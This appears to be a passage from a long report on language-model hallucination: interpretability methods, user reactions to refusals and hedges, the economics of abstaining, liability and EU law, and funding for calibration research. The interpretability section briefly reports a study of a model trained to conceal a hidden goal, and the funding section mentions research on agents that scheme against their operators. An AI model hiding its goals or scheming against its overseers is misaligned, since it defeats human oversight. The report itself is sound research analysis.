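Developers could instead train a network that is easier to understand from the start. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which training forces most weights to be zero, leaving each neuron with only a few connections. For each simple task, the researchers then removed every part the model could do without. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well. Deleting only these circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the model did depend on them.

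A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an explanation people could understand, which was not true of dense models.

The main drawback is inefficiency. If only 1% of weights can be nonzero, a network needs 100 times as many weights in total to have the same number of nonzero ones. AI processors are designed to multiply full grids of numbers, so most of the computation is wasted unless engineers find a way to skip the zeros. A developer would have to accept a much weaker model or pay much more. The tests so far have also used simple tasks and small models; the dense model used for comparison in the follow-up had 70 million parameters.

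OpenAI's researchers have tried to avoid this penalty by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. If this works at scale, OpenAI could keep serving customers with the dense model while researchers study the sparse one. They would still have to show that the two models compute their answers in the same way, a question that also applies to Anthropic's substitute model.

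### Whether the explanations are worth the money

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. McDougall and colleagues write that over the year before *Gemma Scope 2* they became less excited about inventing new kinds of autoencoder, but remained interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in debugging strange behaviour. They also list as an open problem whether anyone can find practical tasks for comparing autoencoders with simple methods, and how well autoencoders would do on them.

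Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, and Laura Hiscott went further in a May 2025 essay called "The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability". Researchers have continued this work. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), which cites the essay, is an attempt to make circuits easier to extract, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model. These papers show that researchers find the tools useful for research, which is a less demanding standard than making a product more reliable.

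The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. If an operator already knows what she wants to detect, such as wrong answers, she can label examples and train a probe for a tiny fraction of the cost of a dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simple tools may be enough to test an existing hypothesis. They argue that the expensive method is useful because it suggests hypotheses nobody would have thought of. For example, they set out to show that Claude doesn't plan its rhymes, but found features for the rhyming word "rabbit" active before the line had begun. They admit that they didn't write down their predictions in advance, so their claim to have been surprised is subjective.

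Anthropic also studied a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but the goal was evident in its internal features. Finding a problem this way is useful, but Lindsey and colleagues say that their method would very likely miss important safety problems, so failing to find one should only slightly increase confidence that a model is safe.

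The best argument for tracing the circuits behind hallucination is that it can suggest a repair. If recognising a name is enough to switch off the "can't answer" features, developers could train the model on more questions it can't answer about famous people. They could then check with an ordinary benchmark whether it invents fewer papers, without tracing another circuit.

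## Who pays when a model says it does not know

In September 2025, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in The Conversation that users will leave a chatbot that often says "I don't know", and that estimating uncertainty multiplies the computation behind each answer. He was responding to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which OpenAI had just published. Xing concluded that consumer products will stay overconfident, and that only buyers for whom mistakes are very expensive, in fields such as medicine, finance and logistics, will pay for a model that reports its uncertainty.

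### How often a model would have to abstain

Xing asked readers to imagine ChatGPT declining 30% of queries. That figure is his own estimate, not a result from the paper. The paper's closest figure comes from a hypothetical case in which 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, and it doesn't measure the share of users' questions that a model can't answer.

He also called hallucination mathematically inevitable, but Kalai and colleagues say this is true only of base models. The factor of two in their error bound comes from comparing generation with the "Is this valid?" test, though he attributed it to mistakes that accumulate as a model predicts one word after another. The proof doesn't depend on next-word prediction, and Kalai and colleagues remark that, statistically, producing one word at a time matters no more for a language model than for a human speaker. Post-trained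 models can escape the bound by abstaining, so how often they abstain is largely their developer's choice.

How often a model should decline to answer depends on the questions and on how well it can tell its good answers from its bad ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding over half of the model's valid answers. The model would then answer fewer than 40 out of 100 questions. The paper attributes this loss to weak discrimination between good and bad answers, since published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

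Models can abstain much more often than Xing's 30% on obscure questions, as GPT-5-mini did when it declined to answer most of SimpleQA. On well-covered topics, they may rarely need to abstain. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references when asked about broadly settled science. So 30% is plausible for difficult factual questions, but probably much too high for everything people ask a chatbot.

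### How people react to refusals

The most direct test of the first premise is *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 599 American adults each rated 18 answers from what looked like a live AI system. One group saw no refusals, while the others saw two or four, either without a reason or with a short one, such as conflicting information. In every group, half of the remaining answers were true and half were false.

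People liked true answers best, then false ones, then refusals. The table shows their average satisfaction with the refusals on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Refusals among 18 answers | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare, but its effect was not statistically significant when they were frequent. The published averages imply that false answers scored about 1.6 points higher than refusals, even though participants rated them as less accurate than true ones. A model trained on these ratings alone would learn never to refuse, because even an answer certain to be false would score higher than a refusal.

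But refusals did not measurably change participants' overall opinion of the system. At the end, participants rated its warmth, competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and their intention to use it again. The five groups' combined scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.70). The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others.

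This is some evidence against Xing's premise, but the experiment was an easy test of whether users would stay. The researchers paid participants to finish a session of about 17 minutes, and participants had no rival chatbot to switch to. In another respect the test was hard, because refusals replaced true and false answers equally. The remaining answers were therefore no more accurate, and participants had no reason to value the refusals. A well-calibrated model would mostly withhold wrong answers.

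### How people react to hedged answers

A model can also express doubt without refusing to answer. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out uncertain details and asking questions. A model asked for a birthday, for instance, could reply "sometime in autumn" instead of inventing a date.

Wording strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after the neutral "I would answer it's", and 96% after "I am certain it's". The reported percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little.

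Relying less on a model helps users only if the answers they reject are wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges made participants agree with the system less often and answer more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

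Other experiments found no such benefit. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. In another study it cites, people followed an AI's recommendations more often when the AI displayed high confidence, but their decisions did not improve. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so a warning that it was unsure was of little use to them.

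A model's stated confidence has to match its actual chance of being right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested explanations whose wording reflected the model's confidence. For all three models tested, these explanations brought people's confidence closer to the model's accuracy and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

A seller may lose less goodwill when its model hedges than when it refuses to answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people, whose average confidence in their own decisions was about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. Some doubt may even help, since *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a finding that people trusted a model more when it expressed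 a medium level of uncertainty. But people also rely too much on overconfident models, as that paper's title states, which is a problem for a careful seller.

None of these experiments measured whether customers stayed. Conversation logs can't fully show this either, because they record what users say next but little about what users believe or later decide (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026). A developer could find out by randomly giving some customers a more cautious model and comparing cancellation rates after several months.

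ChatGPT's growth is the closest public evidence on whether users leave when a model says it does not know. OpenAI released the GPT-5 family in August 2025, including GPT-5-mini, which it offered to free users who had reached their limit on the main model. OpenAI reported 700 million weekly ChatGPT users that August and 800 million in October. Users did not leave in large numbers, though much else changed in those months and most users don't ask SimpleQA questions.

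### When answering pays

The second premise is true of only some methods. By the earlier estimates, an answer costs eleven times as much with ten extra samples, but only about 3% more with a trained probe. A consumer company could afford the probe, but whether it would want to act on the score depends on what right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are worth to it.

Let V be the value of a right answer, H the harm of a wrong one and A the annoyance of an abstention. If an answer has a probability p of being right, then

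expected value of answering = pV − (1 − p)H

expected value of abstaining = −A

Answering is better when the first line exceeds the second, which rearranges to

p > (H − A) / (V + H)

If abstaining causes no annoyance and V is 1, this threshold equals H/(1 + H), the one examiners use for correctness. Annoyance lowers the threshold. For a user with V = 1, H = 3 and A = 0.5, it is 2.5/4, or 62.5%.

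Suppose the seller gains as much as the user from a right answer and loses as much from an abstention, because annoyed customers leave, but bears only a fifth of the harm from a wrong answer. For the seller, H is 0.6 and the threshold for answering is 0.1/1.6, or about 6%. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the user expects to lose 1.8 from receiving it and 0.5 from an abstention, so she would rather the model declined. The seller expects to lose 0.12 from the answer and 0.5 from an abstention, so it would rather the model guessed. Perfect calibration would not resolve this conflict, because the user and the seller prefer different actions even when they agree on the probability.

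The table gives the seller's threshold for an ordinary question and for one where a mistake does much more harm, with V held at 1 and A at 0.5.

| Share of harm the seller bears | Ordinary question (H = 3) | High-stakes question (H = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Always answer | 25% |
| 20% | 6% | 86% |
| 50% | 40% | 94% |
| 100% | 62.5% | 97% |

High stakes make a seller cautious even when it bears only a fifth of the harm, which supports Xing's prediction about medicine. But if the seller bears almost none of the harm, even a medical product will guess far more than its users would want. Xing's division between consumer and professional products therefore leaves out an important factor, the share of the harm that the seller bears.

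If a good explanation or a useful partial answer halved annoyance (A) to 0.25, the seller's threshold for ordinary questions would also rise, from 6% to 22%, without any change in the law. Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that explanations can reduce annoyance only while refusals are rare.

### Who bears the harm

Contracts leave most of the harm with the customer. In its consumer terms of December 2024, OpenAI told users to check output for accuracy before relying on it and capped its liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year and lost $10,000 by following a wrong answer could recover at most $240, about 2% of the loss. The seller's expected share is even smaller because many people never trace a loss to a chatbot or never make a claim.

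A business that offers its own customers a chatbot has less protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The sum was small, but a company whose chatbot answers millions of questions could face many such claims.

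Search engines may be losing some of their protection too. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that in May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for harmful false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. (The headline figure differs from the 11% on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard.) According to Voss, the court treated the summary as Google's "own statement" rather than as a search result. The decision doesn't bind other courts in Germany or elsewhere. If higher courts agree, the ruling will matter for Xing's argument because it concerns a free consumer product, the kind he expected to stay overconfident.

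American courts have mostly punished users. According to Voss, a public tracker had counted 1,598 US cases involving citations invented by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after filing briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. These penalties affect AI developers only indirectly, by giving law firms a reason to pay more for a tool that doesn't invent cases. Deloitte Australia likewise bore the cost in October 2025, when it gave a partial refund for a government review that was priced at about AU$440,000 and contained fabricated references.

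Insurance could turn such losses into a regular premium that reflects how unreliable a model is. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun to cover losses from chatbot errors, through a policy developed by the start-up Armilla. The policy pays only if a system performs worse than the insurer expected, so someone has to measure its error rate first. A business would gain from using a more cautious model if the insurer charged less to cover it. But in November 2025 the same newspaper reported that several large American insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude AI claims from corporate policies. An exclusion leaves the risk with the business that uses the model. That may make the business more careful about what it buys, but it does not charge the developer.

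### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates accuracy directly, mainly in systems for uses it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their instructions for use must state that level and how the provider measured it. Article 13 requires the systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and for a large company the limit is the higher of the two.

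These duties have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, in force since 27 July, had postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Among Xing's three industries, they will cover much medical AI and some financial AI, but ordinary logistics planning is not on the list.

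A general chatbot is not high-risk just because people ask it medical questions. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to inform companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Neither rule requires a chatbot to tell its user how likely a particular answer is to be wrong.

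Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention calibration, and it could encourage guessing. If a provider reports accuracy as the share of all questions answered correctly, abstaining lowers the reported figure, just as it does on most benchmarks. Regulators could avoid this by asking for error and abstention rates together.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may have more effect on what a seller pays. It treats software as a product, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and doesn't let a manufacturer exclude its liability by contract. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Someone hurt by a defective medical chatbot might therefore have a claim against its manufacturer, but the directive wouldn't cover someone who only lost money on bad tax advice.

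### Low hallucination as a selling point

Developers have already begun to advertise caution, whether or not the law requires it. In their summary of the 2025 paper for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. A year later Google went further, saying that Gemini 4 Carbon makes fewer unsupported claims than Gemini 4 Argon, released two weeks before, and doesn't fabricate a result when it can't complete an action (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026).

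Despite its caution, Carbon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, one point more than Claude Opus 5.5. It also cost less to run on the index's tests, at $7.76 per task, than Claude Fable 5.1, which cost $12.99 and gives far more wrong answers on AA-Omniscience. Tom's Hardware suggests that a low hallucination score could be a significant selling point to governments and institutions.

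This is the best evidence against Xing's view that reliability has to be an expensive speciality, although the price is not a measure of what Google spent to make Carbon cautious. Much cheaper models are available, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which costs about a thirteenth as much per task and scores 32 on the index. An operator with a tight budget may therefore still choose a less reliable model.

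A developer can still top the index without such caution, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked below it despite having less than half its hallucination rate, according to Live in the Future. Xing predicted that buyers like cyber defenders, who lose hours of work to a false alarm or an invented vulnerability, would pay for a model that admits doubt. Carbon has not yet reached most such customers, as Google first offered it to a limited group of defenders.

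## What governments and foundations have paid for

A seller that bears little of the harm from wrong answers has little reason to pay for research on preventing them. Philanthropists make a similar argument for funding it themselves. Schmidt Sciences argues in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* that companies often have weaker incentives to fund basic safety research than to improve their products, and calls such research a global public good. Governments and foundations have announced many programmes of this kind, but the amounts can't simply be added together, because the funders describe their aims differently and often pay into each other's funds.

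### How to count the money

Each programme falls into one of three classes, based on what the funder said the money was for. Earmarked money, as in the first section, is specifically for calibration, uncertainty quantification, OOD detection or explainability. Broad programmes list at least one of these among several aims. General AI safety programmes name none of them as a main aim, although some of their grants may involve them.

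To avoid double counting, this section lists each sum only under the programme that awards it to researchers. For example, if a foundation gives $1 million to a government fund, which then awards it to a laboratory, all three may announce the same $1 million.

### DARPA's earmarked programmes

Most of the earmarked money comes from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military. Its Explainable AI (XAI) programme ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page says the programme was needed because soldiers would have to understand and appropriately trust machines that could not explain their decisions.

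DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in fiscal 2018, $18.8 million in 2019 and a request of $26.1 million for 2020. Including the request, the total for those three years is $62.3 million. XAI's budget grew, but its share of its parent AI project fell from 25% to 16%.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes three kinds of work that DARPA funded: more explainable models, better interfaces for presenting explanations, and research on the psychology of explanation. DARPA complained that existing systems gave no explanations, or gave ones that were too detailed or meant nothing to the user. Teams first tested their prototypes on problems they chose themselves. For 2020, DARPA planned tests on problems chosen by the government.

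In the programme's experiments, people preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading them could worsen it. These findings about users are useful, but XAI ended before ChatGPT existed, and its researchers worked with far smaller models than today's.

Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) came closer to calibration. DARPA wanted machine learning systems that could communicate how complete their training was for a given task and how likely they were to succeed under particular conditions, which existing systems could not do, according to its *CAML* page. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* describes a programme of three years of research followed by a year of demonstrations.

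One product was MindfuL, software that BAE Systems developed with MIT to audit machine learning systems. Its first release could detect when a system was in an environment it had not been trained for, according to a company statement in Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*. This is OOD detection in the easier setting where engineers know what the system was trained on.

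CAML's university awards could be small. Arizona Board of Regents' *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) project* lists a $135,030 award for work from January 2021 to November 2022.

DARPA's programme on unfamiliar situations was the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), which began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023. DARPA asked for more than a detector. As DOT&E's *SAIL-ON* summary explains, it wanted systems that act appropriately in new situations, and it planned to demonstrate them in a military setting. (DOT&E is the Pentagon's office for operational testing.)

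A team from the University of Southern California (USC) and Purdue University taught a system to play Monopoly and then changed the rules. Monopoly suits research on novelty because the researchers know exactly what changed and when, which nobody knows about a chatbot's users. USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020) reports an initial $1.2 million for the team. The University of California, Irvine was to receive $1.6 million over three and a half years, or about $460,000 a year, for work by three professors in a larger team, according to UC Irvine's *ICS Researchers Receive $1.6M DARPA Grant to Advance Machine Learning*. Federal Compass' *Defense Award*, from a contract database, lists $4.9 million committed to the software company Kitware, out of a possible $6.9 million.

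AI Quantified (AIQ) is the newest of the four programmes. Its researchers are testing whether mathematics and better measurement together can guarantee what an AI system will be able to do, when it will fail, and why. On its *AIQ* page, DARPA objects to evaluating AI with quizzes designed for people, because a system that answers a question correctly may get it wrong when someone rewords it. Guaranteeing when a capability will appear is a form of uncertainty quantification, so AIQ counts as earmarked, though a stricter reader could call it broad.

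Kitware also has a $3.7 million contract in this programme, covering testing and a new evaluation toolkit called MAGNET, according to its announcement *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The announcement describes what the company plans to build, so it is not yet evidence that anyone can provide such guarantees for a frontier model.

DARPA's total depends heavily on how its programmes are classified. Its Assured Autonomy programme, which develops safety guarantees for autonomous systems that learn, had a budget of $58.8 million over the same three years in which XAI had $62.3 million. A generous count could include Assured Autonomy because such systems operate in uncertain environments, but it belongs in the general class because its stated purpose is safety in general.

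### What a single grant buys

Individual grants can be more narrowly targeted than programmes. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute granted $200,000 to Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, whose lecture slides on uncertainty appeared in the first section, for *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*. The grant was part of the first round of AI safety funding from the institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

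Dietterich's team proposed to extend conformal prediction to inputs unlike the calibration examples. It planned to base the method's scores partly on anomaly detection, so that the method would respond when an input belonged to a new class or the incoming data changed. For systems that plan a series of actions, the team proposed ruling out unsafe outcomes before choosing the most valuable plan.

A $200,000 grant can pay for a few people to develop theory and algorithms, but not for thorough checks of a frontier model. At the earlier estimate of $40 for a generalist to check a long answer, it would cover 5,000 answers. Checking one confidence level in 20 subjects takes about 17,300 answers.

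National research councils sometimes make much larger awards. In February 2024 the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council announced £80 million for nine AI research hubs, an average of about £9 million each. Each award funds many researchers at several universities over several years. One hub studies the mathematics of probabilistic AI, which includes methods for quantifying uncertainty.

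### Broad programmes

DARPA also funds uncertainty research as part of broader work. In its basic research budget, it requested $16.5 million for fiscal 2020 to start Foundational Artificial Intelligence Science. The aims included helping AI systems handle uncertainty and measuring the limits of their performance, but also speeding up the discovery of new molecules. In the same budget, DARPA requested $14.5 million for Learning with Less Labels, which addressed the large amount of labelled data that training requires. Neither request includes a separate figure for uncertainty research.

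The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023 with Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and its partner Good Ventures. They planned to spend $20 million on systems that remain safe in extreme events and on ways to monitor them for anomalous behaviour. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards that October. The $20 million includes the foundations' contribution, so adding that contribution again under Coefficient Giving would count it twice.

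Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest programme of this kind, Safeguarded AI, with a headline figure of £59 million. Its original design had three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a proof that an AI controller meets that standard. A computer can check the proof even if nobody understands how the controller works.

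The model of the world represents uncertainty as ranges. Suppose engineers know only that each of two power lines has between a 1% and a 3% chance of failing in a storm, and that the failures are independent. The chance that both fail is then between 0.01% and 0.09%, so the system can be proved to meet a safety rule that allows at most 0.1%. It might also meet a limit of 0.05%, but this can't be proved, so the system can't be certified under that rule. These ranges describe uncertainty about the world, but they don't tell a chatbot's user whether an answer is right.

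ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 projects on the underlying theory. Seven of the titles mention probability, randomness or stochastic models, but none mentions language models' confidence in their answers.

ARIA had planned to give £18 million of the programme's headline £59 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. It offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, then cancelled this part of the programme in what it calls a "strategic pivot". It also changed the programme's aim. In November 2025 ARIA still said it wanted to develop the safety standards needed for "transformational AI". It now says it wants to show how fleets of AI agents could model and verify critical systems, such as those that combine software with physical equipment. The £59 million figure did not change, so it is a poor guide to how much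 now goes to making AI models themselves more reliable.

Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for its first 27 AI safety projects in February 2025, an average of about $370,000 each. It has since supported projects on models that use extra computation to reason before they answer. The foundation says today's evaluations often fail when inputs differ from those a model was trained or tested on, and one of its aims is to learn why models behave differently under such shifts.

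Coefficient Giving's technical safety call, issued in February 2025 under its old name, was larger. The foundation expected to spend about $40 million across 21 research areas, none of which was calibration. Seven concerned model transparency, including interpretability, monitoring a model's activations, and designing networks that are easier to understand.

### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit laboratory LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. According to news reports, it received about $30 million in initial donations from backers including Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Its main project, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would not pursue goals of its own. Calibrated probabilities are central to the design, but LawZero's stated purpose is to make advanced AI safe, so it counts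 as broad.

The idea is to consider many explanations of the data instead of relying on the most likely one. Suppose an AI agent proposes an action, and three theories fit what is known.

| Theory | Probability that the theory is right | Chance of harm if it is right | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 10% |

A system that used only the most likely theory would report no risk. Averaging over all three gives a risk of 13%, and an operator who tolerates at most 5% would block the action. Scientist AI could act as a safeguard on other companies' agents in this way.

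This is the Bayesian average from the section on computation, applied to theories about the world instead of a network's weights. Bengio and his colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate it. They would then have to show that the approximation is calibrated on the cases that matter most, such as new and dangerous actions, which have few labelled examples.

### General safety money

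The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs the Alignment Project. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the first round received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. About one in 13 succeeded, and the average grant was £450,000. The article is a secondary source, published on the website of a company that sells grant-search software.

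Several funders in the other categories are also connected to the Alignment Project. Schmidt Sciences supports it, and LawZero received an Alignment Project grant for Scientist AI. This report counts that grant here and the donations that launched LawZero under LawZero. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the project, so some of what looks like government spending is company money. If all of OpenAI's contribution went into the first round, it made up about a fifth of that round's total.

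The AI Security Institute also has smaller schemes. Its *Grants* page describes a Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, that offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on subjects including cyber-attacks and misuse. The institute has also chosen 20 projects on risks to wider systems such as financial markets and energy grids.

The AI Safety Fund also mixes company and foundation money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set it up in late 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences. The most recent awards in the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* totalled over $5 million and went to 11 organisations, chosen from more than 100 proposals. The projects include work on biological threats, cybersecurity and AI agents that scheme against their operators, but no project title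 mentions calibration, uncertainty, unfamiliar inputs or explanation.

### The count

The table lists each programme under one class. The figures for CAML, SAIL-ON and AIQ are sums of individual awards, so the full cost of those programmes is higher.

| Class | Funder and programme | Years | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earmarked | DARPA, XAI | Fiscal 2018–2020 | $62.3 million | AI that can explain its conclusions |
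| Earmarked | DARPA, CAML | 2021–2022 | $0.1 million, one award | Systems that can judge their own competence |
| Earmarked | DARPA, SAIL-ON | 2019–2023 | $7.7 million, three awards | Acting appropriately in new situations |
| Earmarked | DARPA, AIQ | From 2025 | $3.7 million, one contract | Guarantees of when an AI system will work |
| Earmarked | Future of Life Institute, Dietterich | From 2015 | $0.2 million | Anomaly detection and explanation |
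| Broad | DARPA, Foundational AI Science | Fiscal 2020 | $16.5 million requested | Handling uncertainty, measuring limits, scientific discovery |
| Broad | DARPA, Learning with Less Labels | Fiscal 2020 | $14.5 million requested | Training with less labelled data, including under distribution shift |
| Broad | NSF and partners, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | From 2023 | $20 million planned | Safety in extreme events, monitoring for anomalies |
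| Broad | UK research council, probabilistic AI hub | From 2024 | About £9 million, average hub | Mathematics of probabilistic AI |
| Broad | ARIA, Safeguarded AI | Current | £59 million | Modelling and verifying critical systems |
| Broad | Schmidt Sciences, first 27 projects | From 2025 | $10 million | Understanding and measuring AI safety |
| Broad | Coefficient Giving, technical safety call | 2025 | About $40 million planned | 21 areas, seven on transparency |
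| Broad | Several donors, LawZero | From 2025 | About $30 million | Safe AI that estimates probabilities |
| General | DARPA, Assured Autonomy | Fiscal 2018–2020 | $58.8 million | Safety guarantees for autonomous systems |
| General | UK and partners, Alignment Project | First round, 2026 | £27 million | Making advanced AI safer and more predictable |
| General | AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | From 2025 | £50,000–£200,000 per project | AI safety and security |
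| General | Companies and donors, AI Safety Fund | From 2023 | Over $10 million | Safety research and independent evaluation |

The earmarked amounts total about $74 million, 84% of it for XAI. That figure includes a budget request as well as money already awarded, and some of the SAIL-ON money may never have been spent.

The true total is probably several times larger. DARPA's budgets for similar AI programmes in those years mostly ranged from about $6 million to $26 million a year. If CAML, SAIL-ON and AIQ each cost $10 million to $20 million a year for four years, they would total $120 million to $240 million. Adding about $80 million for all of XAI would bring the earmarked total to roughly $200 million to $300 million over a decade. This is a guess based on the budgets of similar programmes.

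Among the earmarked programmes, only AIQ began after ChatGPT's release. The others produced methods and findings that later researchers could use, but did not fund work on frontier language models.

### How much of the wider money reaches these problems

Of the 47 projects that Schmidt Sciences features, two have titles that suggest a focus on uncertainty, "A Conformal Safety Assurance Framework for Large Language Models" and "Safely Confident Reasoning". Six more concern interpretability, or whether a model's written reasoning is faithful and readable. Another three are arguable, including one whose description calls it a step towards a "Cautious Scientist AI". By this rough count, the share is 17% without the arguable three and 23% with them.

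Titles are an unreliable guide to what a project studies. "Safely Confident Reasoning" may not be about calibration, and "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents" might involve substantial work on uncertainty. The estimates below also assume that projects and research areas receive equal amounts, and that a pound is worth $1.30.

| Programme | Basis for the estimate | Money touching these problems |
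|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences, first 27 projects | 3 to 5 of 27 titles | $1.1–1.9 million |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 call | 7 of 21 research areas | $13 million |
| LawZero | Whole budget | $30 million |
| Alignment Project | Same share as Schmidt Sciences' 47 projects | $6–8 million |
| AI Safety Fund, latest awards | 0 of 11 titles | None |

The total is a little over $50 million, more than half of which comes from counting all of LawZero's work. NSF's programme would add about $7 million if a third of its money went to these problems. ARIA's programme would add much more if its work on probability counted, but that work concerns models of power grids and other systems rather than a language model's answers.

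Explainability and interpretability receive most of the money outside LawZero, just as they do in the earmarked class. Only one of Schmidt Sciences' first 27 projects has a title that clearly concerns uncertainty estimates, and at the average grant size it would have received about $370,000. Few programmes are designed for research on calibration in language models. Funders may regard calibration as a product feature that companies will develop themselves. They may also hope that understanding a network will expose many kinds of fault, including overconfidence.

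### New money and cuts in 2026

The Alignment Project started with £15 million and had almost doubled in size by the time ministers announced its first grants at a summit in India in early 2026. The institute planned to open a second round that summer.

American funders have shown interest in interpretability but had committed no money to it as of their June announcement. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes a joint effort with NSF on problems that matter for national security but have no immediate commercial use. According to SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security*, its focus areas are interpretability, control and robustness against attack. The agencies began with a report and a request for information, which asks researchers for ideas but awards no grants, so AI Forge adds nothing to the count.

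The White House proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half for fiscal 2026, but in January Congress approved about $8.75 billion, roughly 3% less than the year before. Even a small general cut can affect work on uncertainty, because university researchers often fund it with ordinary computer science and statistics grants, which don't appear in lists of AI safety programmes.

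## What companies and investors spend, and how it compares

Only the companies that train frontier models can retrain them, so much of the work on overconfidence has to happen there. Their spending on it is unknown, and it isn't clear whether any of them publishes a budget for calibration, uncertainty estimation or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Researchers who have tried to measure companies' safety work have counted publications rather than spending.

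### Papers and test results

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published one such count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the category that fit it best.

| Category | Papers | Share |
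|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% |
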